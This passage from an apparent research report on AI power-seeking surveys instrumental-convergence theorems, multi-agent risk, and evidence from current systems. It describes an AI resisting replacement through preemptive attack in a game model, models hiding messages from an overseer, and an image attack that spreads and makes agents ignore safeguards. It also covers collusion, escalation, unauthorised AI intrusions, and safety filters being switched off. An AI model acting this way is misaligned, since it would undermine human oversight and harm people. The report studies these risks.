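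The proofs cover optimal agents that can fully observe a finite environment. Real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over but have not proved this. They also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, and say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense takes power from others. The theorems support a version of Goal Pursuit for idealised agents, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

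### Tarsney's definitions of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) wanted a result that did not depend on rewards spread over time. He uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. The agent's position in the tree therefore determines which lotteries are available to it, and the agent has more power if this set is larger in some sense.

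Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. It gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and it prefers the lottery with the highest average value, weighted by the probabilities. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing these values at random, under three conditions:

- No outcome is more likely than another to receive a given value, and swapping values between outcomes never changes the probability.
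- Every range of possible values has some chance of occurring.
- The agent has no chance of being indifferent between all the outcomes.

A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing the values that meets the three conditions. Tarsney proves which of these definitions, if any, each of four kinds of power meets.

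| Kind of power | When position A gives more power than position B | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once some outcomes in B trade names | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once some outcomes in B trade names | Strict |

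A lease that permitted all four buildings would give more power than the narrow lease because it would include everything the narrow lease permits and more. A system that liked the prison best could get it under either lease and would choose between them at random. Every other system would choose the four-building lease, so overall, systems would choose it 87.5 percent of the time.

Interiority requires an advantage that helps with every goal. Suppose a committee will choose by lottery which of four buildings a company constructs. A small campaign can raise any one building's chance to 40 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others, while a large campaign can raise it to 70 percent, leaving 10 percent for each. Unless the system is indifferent to what the company builds, it does better with the large campaign, whichever building it likes best.

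The choice between the original two leases is a case of permuted inclusion, because if the prison and the observatory traded names, the narrow lease would be part of the broad one. Here the broad lease is preferred 75 percent of the time, but Tarsney shows that extra options like these sometimes bring no advantage. In his example, one path leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome X, 1/3 of Y and 1/6 of Z. The other path offers a choice of two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, in the same order, and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If X and Y traded names, the single lottery would match the first of these two. But an agent that prefers X to Y takes the single lottery, and one that prefers Y to X takes the path with two. The two preferences are equally likely, so the additional lottery doesn't make an agent more likely to take that path.

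Tarsney uses these results to defend part of Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from doing nothing. A living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival usually keeps that option open. Free information never removes an option, since an agent can ignore what it learns. This is closely related to a theorem by I. J. Good. The case for acquiring resources is weaker, because it assumes that money or energy would help with any goal.

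He also shows that agents would take risks to gain some kinds of power. If a position is superior by interiority, every agent that cares about the outcome will accept some small risk of a bad result to reach it. But he concedes that real choices almost always close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly.

### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

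Tarsney proves, assuming only his three conditions, that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what most agents would choose.

The island illustrates his proof. Suppose the system can have either a veto or a sponsorship. A veto lets it strike out one building, and the committee then draws one of the other three with equal chances. A sponsorship lets it raise one building's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easy-to-please system values one building at 0 and the rest at 1, while a hard-to-please system values one building at 1 and the rest at 0.

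| System | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Easy-to-please systems choose the veto because it protects them from the one result they dislike, while hard-to-please systems choose the sponsorship because it helps them get the one result they want. In each case, any of the four buildings could be the exception, so the random draw favours none of them. Tarsney can't draw only one kind of system, because every range of values must have some chance, but he can make all other systems as unlikely as he likes.

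Suppose a measure of power ranks the veto above the sponsorship. If nearly all the random systems are hard to please, they will choose the sponsorship, and the measure fails to predict their choice. A measure that ranks the sponsorship higher fails if nearly all are easy to please, and one that ranks the two equally fails in both cases. A similar pair of options exists whenever there are three or more outcomes, so a measure of power must either leave some options unranked or make unreliable predictions.

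### When nearly everything is within reach

The difficulty largely disappears if absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is one of the options. On the island, this would mean choosing the building outright. That option is worth 1 to both kinds of system, so neither would prefer the veto or the sponsorship. Nobody is likely to have absolute power over the world, but expected value changes only gradually as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

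Convergence is therefore a better guide to how a system will behave if it has a good chance of near-absolute power than if it is in a world like the present, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power has serious downsides. This is worrying, because the systems with that chance could do the most damage. Many systems acting at once might keep any one of them from gaining that much power.

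Even then, a system might not seek power if it could fully achieve its goals without it. The easy-to-please system can do so with the veto, so it would accept no risk to gain complete control.

Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would gamble on power when it might fail. The leases allow a rough answer. Suppose that the values of the buildings are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a bid for the broad lease fails with probability p, and that failure is worth 0 to the system. The best of the three buildings has an average value of 3/4, so

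share of goals that favour bidding = (1 − p) × 3/4.

If the bid cannot fail, the share is 75 percent. It falls to 50 percent when p is 1/3 and to 37.5 percent when p is 1/2. Adding more buildings to the broad lease would raise the share, but never above 1 − p. However great the prize, there would be at most a 50 percent chance that a system would try if it expected to fail half the time, and at most a 90 percent chance if it expected to succeed nine times in ten. More capable systems would have less reason to expect failure, but even a fairly low share would be worrying for a superintelligence. Tarsney says a 50 percent chance that the first one tended to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

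### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Gallow argues that people often confuse what would be valuable to have with what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first improving its own mind, because that would delay the milk.

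Like Tarsney, Gallow draws the agent's desires at random, and he allows it to care about how it reaches a result as well as about the result itself. In a one-off choice between any two acts, he finds, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear in more complicated choices, and he identifies three:

- The agent somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance. An unpredictable act averages over many results, so its expected value tends to be middling, whereas a predictable act is more likely to be the best or the worst available.
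- It often favours keeping its present desires. For example, if new desires would lead it to one particular result, while its present ones let it choose between two, keeping them is the better option two times in three when the three results are equally likely to be its favourite.
- It favours acts that leave it more choices later, as in the case of the broad lease.

He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. A bias towards having more choices later may even put survival at risk. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan will probably play.

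The example is artificial, since in ordinary life staying alive and having money usually leave an agent more choices. Gallow accepts that the biases might overlap with power-seeking in particular decisions. But he argues that nobody can infer catastrophe from the biases alone, because an agent may be more likely to do something without being likely to do it.

The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that abandons its goal is not irrational for doing so, because it no longer has the goal that the change would frustrate. This might be true of an agent whose goal simply lapsed, but it is less convincing for an agent that decides beforehand whether to change its goal, since it still ranks its options by the old one.

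Thorstad's main objection is that an agent with several goals may reject a way of advancing some of them if it conflicts with others. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A prediction of catastrophe has to assume that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power.

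Suppose that taking the broad lease means evicting 200 islanders, and that the system counts this as a cost c on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before. If the bid cannot fail, the share of goals that favour the broad lease is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

With no concern for the islanders, 75 percent of systems evict them. The share falls to about 50 percent if c is 0.25, 27 percent if c is 0.5, and zero if c is 1. Moderate concern makes eviction less common but does not rule it out, because some systems will have goals that strongly favour an observatory. Eviction is ruled out only if the system counts it as at least as bad as the difference between its best and worst buildings.

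Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but he thinks nobody has shown that the misalignment will be extreme. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone alive tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives.

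The answer fits Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that systems trained on human language are less likely to take a goal too literally. But a system may understand what people want and still not act on it. GPT-4o was also far from able to carry out the plan.

Sharadin objects that Bostrom never explains what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that the action makes success more likely than it would be otherwise, but this requires an alternative for comparison. If the alternative is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet an applicant might get a job by not pestering the committee. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. The claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until someone adds what the agent could do instead.

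Suppose a system wants to count grains of sand, and can spend 30 days building a second counting machine as fast as the first. If it must stop after T days, it can do T days' worth of counting with one machine, or 2 × (T − 30) days' worth if it pauses to build another. Building is better only if T is more than 60. A system with only a month to work should therefore start counting immediately, while one that wants to count as much sand as possible, with no deadline, has reason to build many machines first.

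Sharadin is right that the answer depends on the comparison, but for open-ended goals the comparison may still favour acquiring more resources. He also thinks any reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources would usually be very weak. If so, even modest concern for people might give a system stronger reasons not to acquire them.

### Goals that come from training

The 75 percent in the lease example depends on each building being equally likely to be the favourite, but developers do not choose goals at random. If training made the prison the favourite nine times in ten, only 10 percent of systems would choose the broad lease. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Tarsney also says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems are even close to random.

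This greatly weakens the argument as a forecast. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument needs power to be useful for the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical of possible goals. They criticise Gallow on the same grounds, because his reassuring results also assume random desires. If training reliably produced systems that wanted to finish a limited task and stop, or that disliked having power over people, we could infer almost nothing from the theorems about how those systems would behave.

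But training may also make power-seeking more common than it would be among systems with random goals. Developers train systems for work that customers will pay for, such as running a business or a research project, and money, information and access help with most of it. A system rewarded for such work may learn to acquire these things. Some people might also deliberately give a system the goal of gaining power.

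Tarsney describes a more modest use of convergence. If seeking power is a default tendency, developers have to remove it, and be confident that they have, before a very capable system gets a real chance to act on it. He considers it unclear how hard this will be. The theorems give developers a reason to check for the tendency, but they don't show whether a particular system has it.

### Seeking power and having it

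The theorems and the objections to them are about whether a system would try to gain power. A separate claim is that a system which already has great power matters whatever it seeks. People often merge the two because both concern powerful AI that could harm people, but the second does not depend on the first.

Suppose Gallow, Thorstad and Sharadin are right, and suppose further that no AI system ever tries to get more power than people give it. People might still give some systems a lot of power because doing so is profitable, as Karnofsky expects. The dam system, for example, never sought control of the reservoir, but its operators connected it to the sluices and the villagers lost their farmland, as the proxy theorem would predict.

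A system does not need goals to have power. Gallow asks why a system couldn't direct air traffic without wanting anything. Perhaps it could, but the passengers' safety would still depend on it keeping the aircraft apart.

Let h be the chance that people hand a system enough power to change the world drastically. If they don't, let s be the chance that it tries to gain that much power, and q the chance that it succeeds. Then

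chance that it ends up with such power = h + (1 − h) × s × q.

With invented figures of 30 percent for h, 50 percent for s and 20 percent for q, the total is 37 percent. If the critics are completely right, s is zero, but the total only falls to 30 percent. If people were much more careful and h were only 1 percent, with s and q at their original values, the total would be about 11 percent, nearly all of it from power-seeking. The dispute about convergence therefore matters most when people are cautious about giving AI systems power.

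A system this powerful might do enormous good, and its goals would strongly influence whether it did. But even excellent goals would not prevent mistakes like misjudging the hillside.

AI systems would be less dangerous if they did not seek power. A system with no interest in keeping its position would not hide mistakes to protect that position or resist being switched off, so people could take back the control they had given it, provided they noticed the problem in time and could manage without the system. Taking back control would not undo harm already done, such as the flooding of a village by a system that operated the sluices.

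## Does it help if there are many AI systems instead of one?

The dam system could flood the village because nothing else on the river was strong enough to stop it. Suppose instead that rival companies have built a thousand AI systems of similar ability, each with its own goal. To get more water, the dam system would have to deal with the systems that run the farms, the railways and the villagers' affairs. Many people find this more reassuring than a single superintelligence, much as they would rather live under a parliament than a king.

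### The case for safety in numbers

A system that tried to take control of everything would have to overcome others about as capable as itself. It could hardly have one of Bostrom's superpowers, since that would mean far exceeding the rest of civilisation at some task, and the rest of civilisation would have AI too. Its motive would also be weaker, because near-absolute power would be harder to reach, and Tarsney finds that power-seeking is easiest to predict when such power is within reach.

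Defenders as well as attackers would have AI. A system that can find a flaw in a bank's software for a thief can also find it for the bank, which can then repair it. Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute about whether defence could keep up in war. Some analysts fear that AI could help one state locate and destroy another's missile submarines, or build a missile defence that lets no missile through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters much. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because a pathogen may spread faster than people can manufacture a vaccine, however quickly an AI designs one.

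People would also have a choice of systems. Companies are already more competent than any individual, as AI Impacts points out, yet people avoid being overpowered by them. People could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for users.

An economy might not need a dominant agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translation or engineering design. Together the services could be superintelligent in every field, and some of them would develop new services. Agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them. A city that wanted a bridge could ask one service for designs, have another look for weaknesses in them, and leave the choice to its engineers. Drexler argues that this arrangement allows competition and adversarial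 checks, and that collusion among the systems would be easy to disrupt.

Drexler also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This claim is more doubtful, because handing them over may be profitable, as Karnofsky expects. Drexler himself sees "ample risks" in a world of AI services, which could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

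### Making peace pay

If some systems become agents with goals of their own, the law could give them and humans a reason to leave each other alone. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the relationship between humans and AI systems as a game. Under current law, an AI system is its maker's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would benefit from replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. The system has reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals after being replaced. Each side therefore has an incentive to disable the other first.

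Invented payoffs show the structure. Each number is what one side gets, depending on its own choice and the other side's.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Attacking is better in both columns, so both sides attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help much, because it already expects to be switched off. Promising never to switch it off does not help much either, because people cannot credibly commit to that as AI becomes more capable.

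Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue, but they could enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug. Both sides would gain from each bargain, and a war would end this trade.

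Suppose future trade is worth 5 to each side and happens only if both keep the peace. Mutual peace is then worth 8 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4. Each side now does best by keeping the peace if the other does too. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side still has to trust the other.

Trade also has to be worth enough to the AI. In this example, if people could offer it less than 1, attacking would again be its better option. Salib and Goldstein answer that people may have something to sell even when AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of AI labour produces 1,000 pages of design or 10 clean rooms, while an hour of human labour produces one page or one room. The AI gives up 100 pages for each room it cleans, so it gains by hiring a person to clean one for fewer than 100 pages.

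The argument does not guarantee a living wage. If another machine is cheap to build, it can clean the rooms, and the price of cleaning falls to whatever the machine costs to run. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work no longer paid for their feed. Trade therefore protects people best while AI labour is scarce and neither side expects to win a conflict easily. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are "not a panacea", and the argument would be weakest for a superintelligence that could win with little loss.

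### How many systems have to fail?

The benefit of numbers depends on how many systems it takes to cause the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 systems and each has a 0.1 percent chance of going badly wrong in any year, independently of the rest. If any one of them can cause a disaster alone, for example by releasing a pathogen, then

yearly risk = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent.

Each system would go wrong only once in a thousand years on average, but if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, one is more likely than not this year. If a majority must go wrong in the same year, the risk is less than 1 in 10^1,200.

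Both results assume that the systems fail independently, but copies of one model share its flaws. The table compares 1,000 different systems with 1,000 copies of ten models and 1,000 copies of one model. It assumes that all copies of a model fail together and that each model has a 0.1 percent chance of failing.

| Systems needed for a disaster | 1,000 different systems | 10 models, 100 copies of each | 1 model, 1,000 copies |
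|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 501 | Negligible | Negligible | 0.1% |

Copying reduces the risk when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, because fewer separate things can go wrong, but it removes most or all of the protection of having many systems when a disaster needs many failures. The table also makes copies look safer than they are, because a model that does 1,000 different jobs is used in far more situations than a system that does one, so a hidden flaw has more chances to appear.

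Defence changes the top row. If the other systems stop a fraction d of failures before they do harm, the yearly risk from 1,000 different systems is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × (1 − d))^1000.

Stopping 90 percent of failures reduces the risk from 63 to 9.5 percent, and stopping 99 percent reduces it to about 1 percent. The defenders would have to stop 99.9 percent just to bring the risk down to that of one undefended system. They might manage this against software attacks, which leave traces and often take several steps, but it would be much harder against anything that does its damage in a single step.

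### Shared flaws and secret cooperation

The real world may be closer to the columns with many copies. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many AI agents to run on a few similar underlying models, because training a leading model is expensive. These models also learn from much of the same data, so even rival companies' systems may share weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues note that some newer developers have produced leading models more cheaply, which could increase variety.

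A fault can also spread from one system to another. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers simulated a network of up to a million AI agents and gave one of them an image containing a hidden attack. The attack made the agent ignore its safeguards and pass the image on in ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to infect every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough for a million agents. If people relied on some of those agents to guard against the others, the attack would compromise the guards too.

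Systems can also fail to check one another by cooperating when people need them to compete, which Hammond and colleagues call collusion. After German petrol stations began using software that adjusted prices to market conditions, profit margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competing stations. The evidence strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high. This could happen without their developers intending it, since a program rewarded for profit may learn that undercutting a rival starts a price war.

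Language models can coordinate more deliberately. In another study, researchers had one model hide a message in harmless-looking text for a second model to read, while a third model, the overseer, watched for hidden messages. GPT-4 got messages past the overseer 26 percent of the time, and the weaker GPT-3.5 did so 18 percent of the time. Messages got through more often when the sender and receiver shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test worked together to break into another company.

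These results don't refute Drexler, who claims that people can disrupt collusion by arranging the systems well, for example by using different models and limiting communication between them. But using many systems doesn't automatically provide checks, so people have to design the checks and test whether they work.

### When every system does its job

Groups of AI systems can cause harm even when no member has a fault. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for systems that share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. They trained one model on American rules for making way for an ambulance, under which drivers pull to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Each model learned its country's rule correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions.

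Better communication would solve most problems of this kind, but it may not solve conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Wars and overfishing are examples. In one experiment, researchers put language models in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options.

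A balance of power deters war only if each side can judge the other's strength, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that states could do this with AI. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of it are unreliable. One side may also have secretly disabled part of the other's defences. Two states could therefore both expect to win and choose to fight.

AI systems can come into conflict over a shared resource without fighting. Suppose that 1,000 farms draw water from the same underground reserve, and that each farm has an AI system that faithfully serves its owner. Pumping one more unit earns the owner $1 but eventually costs the farms $5 in total, or half a cent each. Each system pumps the extra unit because its owner gains $1 and loses only half a cent from doing so. But when all 1,000 systems do the same, each owner gains $1 and loses $5. Together they empty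 the reserve, though no owner wanted that and no farm could have done it alone.

Language models have done poorly at problems like this. In tests reported by Hammond and colleagues, groups of models shared a fishing lake, a pasture and a limited capacity for pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, and AI could help people monitor agreements and find compromises. But greater intelligence does not remove the incentive to overuse a shared resource, because restraint by a cleverer system on one farm would still save almost nothing.

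Waste heat would work in the same way on a planetary scale. By Balbi and Lingam's equation, a thousand systems that each added as much heat as humanity does now would warm the Earth by about 11°C, though each alone would add only about 0.01°C. This could happen without any coordination between the systems, and switching off any one of them would make hardly any difference.

### What competition rewards

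Systems that avoided such harms might also lose ground to those that did not. Critch (2021) tells a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in which companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and companies that refuse it fall behind. The automated companies begin trading mainly with one another in materials, construction and utilities, and they retire their workers on generous terms. They sell people so many cheap goods that courts can find no harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which they need.

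Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In the last version, countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives each version, whichever company or machine takes a given step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if the people at the front change places or one wanders off. Correcting or shutting down one company may therefore achieve little if another takes its place.

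It is not obvious why companies whose AI systems faithfully served their owners would let those owners suffocate. Feeding people and keeping the air breathable would cost a rich automated economy very little. Suppose that two companies could double in size every year if they reinvested everything, and that one spends a share c of its output on people's needs. After t years,

its size relative to its rival = (1 − c)^t.

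After ten years, the company is still 90 percent of its rival's size if c is 1 percent, but only 11 percent if c is 20 percent. A modestly generous company therefore falls behind slowly, and could probably sustain its generosity for decades.

Keeping people in control may slow a company's growth much more than supporting them does. Suppose that waiting for people to approve decisions makes a company double in size every two years instead of every year. After ten years it has doubled five times, while a rival that doesn't wait has doubled ten times. If they started at the same size, the company is now one thirty-second as large as its rival. Its directors might reasonably tell their AI to stop asking for approval, while wishing that every other company would keep requiring it. The AI would be obeying them, but they would no longer know what it was giving up to keep pace.

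Critch recommends making individual systems care strongly about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure on them. A rule that required every company to wait for approval would remove the disadvantage of waiting, if all countries enforced it. Competition also does not always select for ruthlessness. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, its effect depended on the systems' starting dispositions. Groups of language models played a cooperation game over several generations, and later players inherited successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, whereas cooperation among GPT-4 models started at about 70 percent and declined.

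### Institutions that stop needing people

Even without a struggle between systems, people could lose influence because institutions no longer needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that institutions depend on human work, so they have a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers, whose money comes largely from wages, account for about 70 percent of spending.

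AI that did the work more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence, because people without jobs cannot strike and have little to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. The losses could reinforce one another, because companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to shape laws and opinion in favour of replacing more.

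Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. If output grew 24-fold in a decade, as in the slower version of Binder's forecast, while people's income doubled, their share would fall to about a twelfth of what it had been. When disempowerment is absolute, machines outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

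In this account, no system has to seek power or disobey its owner. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single decisive event. Testing each system for dangerous behaviour would not reveal this risk, because it comes from how much of society's work the systems do together.

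*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment might itself interrupt progress, by provoking voters to restrict AI or by leaving companies with too few customers. People can also keep their influence without working, as pensioners do because governments take their votes seriously, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made its state rich.

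These examples offer some hope, especially where strong institutions exist before the money arrives. But pensioners vote in countries that still need workers, and Norway still needs citizens to staff its police, army and civil service. Nobody has seen how a state behaves when it no longer depends on human cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even cruel governments have so far depended on it, which limited how long they could ignore people's basic needs.

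### Would a balance protect people outside it?

If several AI systems did hold one another in check, none of them could take everything, but this might do little to protect people who had no power of their own. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by dividing Poland. But rivalry protected Belgium for most of the nineteenth century, because no great power wanted another to have it. In both cases, the weaker country's safety depended on whether its stronger neighbours gained more by dividing it or by leaving it alone.

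People would be safer if they were part of the balance of power among AI systems, either by owning things the systems needed or by controlling the systems' electricity and hardware. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant to let both people and AI systems gain from trade, but people would gain less if the systems stopped needing what people sold.

A few systems that cared about people could also represent their interests. If one of ten equally strong systems acted entirely for people and the ten divided the economy peacefully, people would control a tenth of it. After 24-fold growth, that tenth would be more than twice today's total output. This is an important advantage over having a single system, which could leave people with nothing if it were indifferent to them.

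However, nobody can divide the atmosphere in this way. If nine systems heated the planet, the tenth could keep its share cool for humans only inside sealed buildings. Otherwise, it would have to persuade, pay or force the others to stop. Rendall and colleagues expect systems that do not prioritize gaining power to lose influence to those that do, so the tenth system's position might also weaken over time.

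### When numbers help

Having many AI systems lowers the risk when a disaster requires many of them to act together, when they differ enough to have different flaws, and when other systems can stop a failure before it does lasting damage. It also helps if people keep enough power to bargain. Having more of them raises the risk when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, or when the systems compete for something everyone needs and no agreement restrains them.

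A system's behaviour matters in all these cases because it is part of what keeps the other systems in check. A defender that misses an attack, or joins it, leaves everyone less safe. If 1,000 different systems could each cause a disaster, with a combined risk of 63 percent a year, making one of them perfectly safe would reduce that risk by only about 0.04 percentage points. Making every system ten times safer would reduce it to 9.5 percent. If all 1,000 were copies of one model, its developer could make them all ten times safer by correcting that model.

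## What have existing systems shown?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so evidence about how one would behave must come from weaker systems. Researchers have measured how well existing systems do at some of the tasks that tend to confer power, which bears on premise 1. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations without permission. In the largest case, investigators could read what the agents had written during the break-ins, which bears on premise 4.

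### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled persuader in four experiments and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

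The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
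| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but didn't significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Speed was enough to beat world champions in these conversations, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider it irrelevant to most real work.

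The last experiment measured action as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that trained people are already close to the limit in such fields. It doesn't refute their prediction, since few people would regard a small gift to a children's charity as against their interests.

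When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fits Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that people may be hard to manipulate over long periods. But a temporary effect can be enough when a decision can't be reversed, such as a vote in an election.

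### Attacking a simulated network

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

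With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Performance was still improving when the models reached the testers' limit on computing.

The testers told the models to attack and gave them access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

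A simple calculation shows why alarms matter so much. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let a be the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If attempts are independent and the attacker keeps trying,

chance of eventual success = s ÷ (s + a × (1 − s)).

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Eventual success if s is 30% | Eventual success if s is 60% |
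|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

The simulation corresponds to the top row. If a company never notices failed attempts, a system that can run many copies of itself hardly needs to be reliable, but extra copies don't help against a company that notices every failure. Good defences would probably also lower s. How much power this skill gives a system outside the test therefore depends heavily on the target, and many real organisations have poor defences.

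### Helping novices in a laboratory

The results were weaker when AI had to rely on people to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models with the safety filters switched off.

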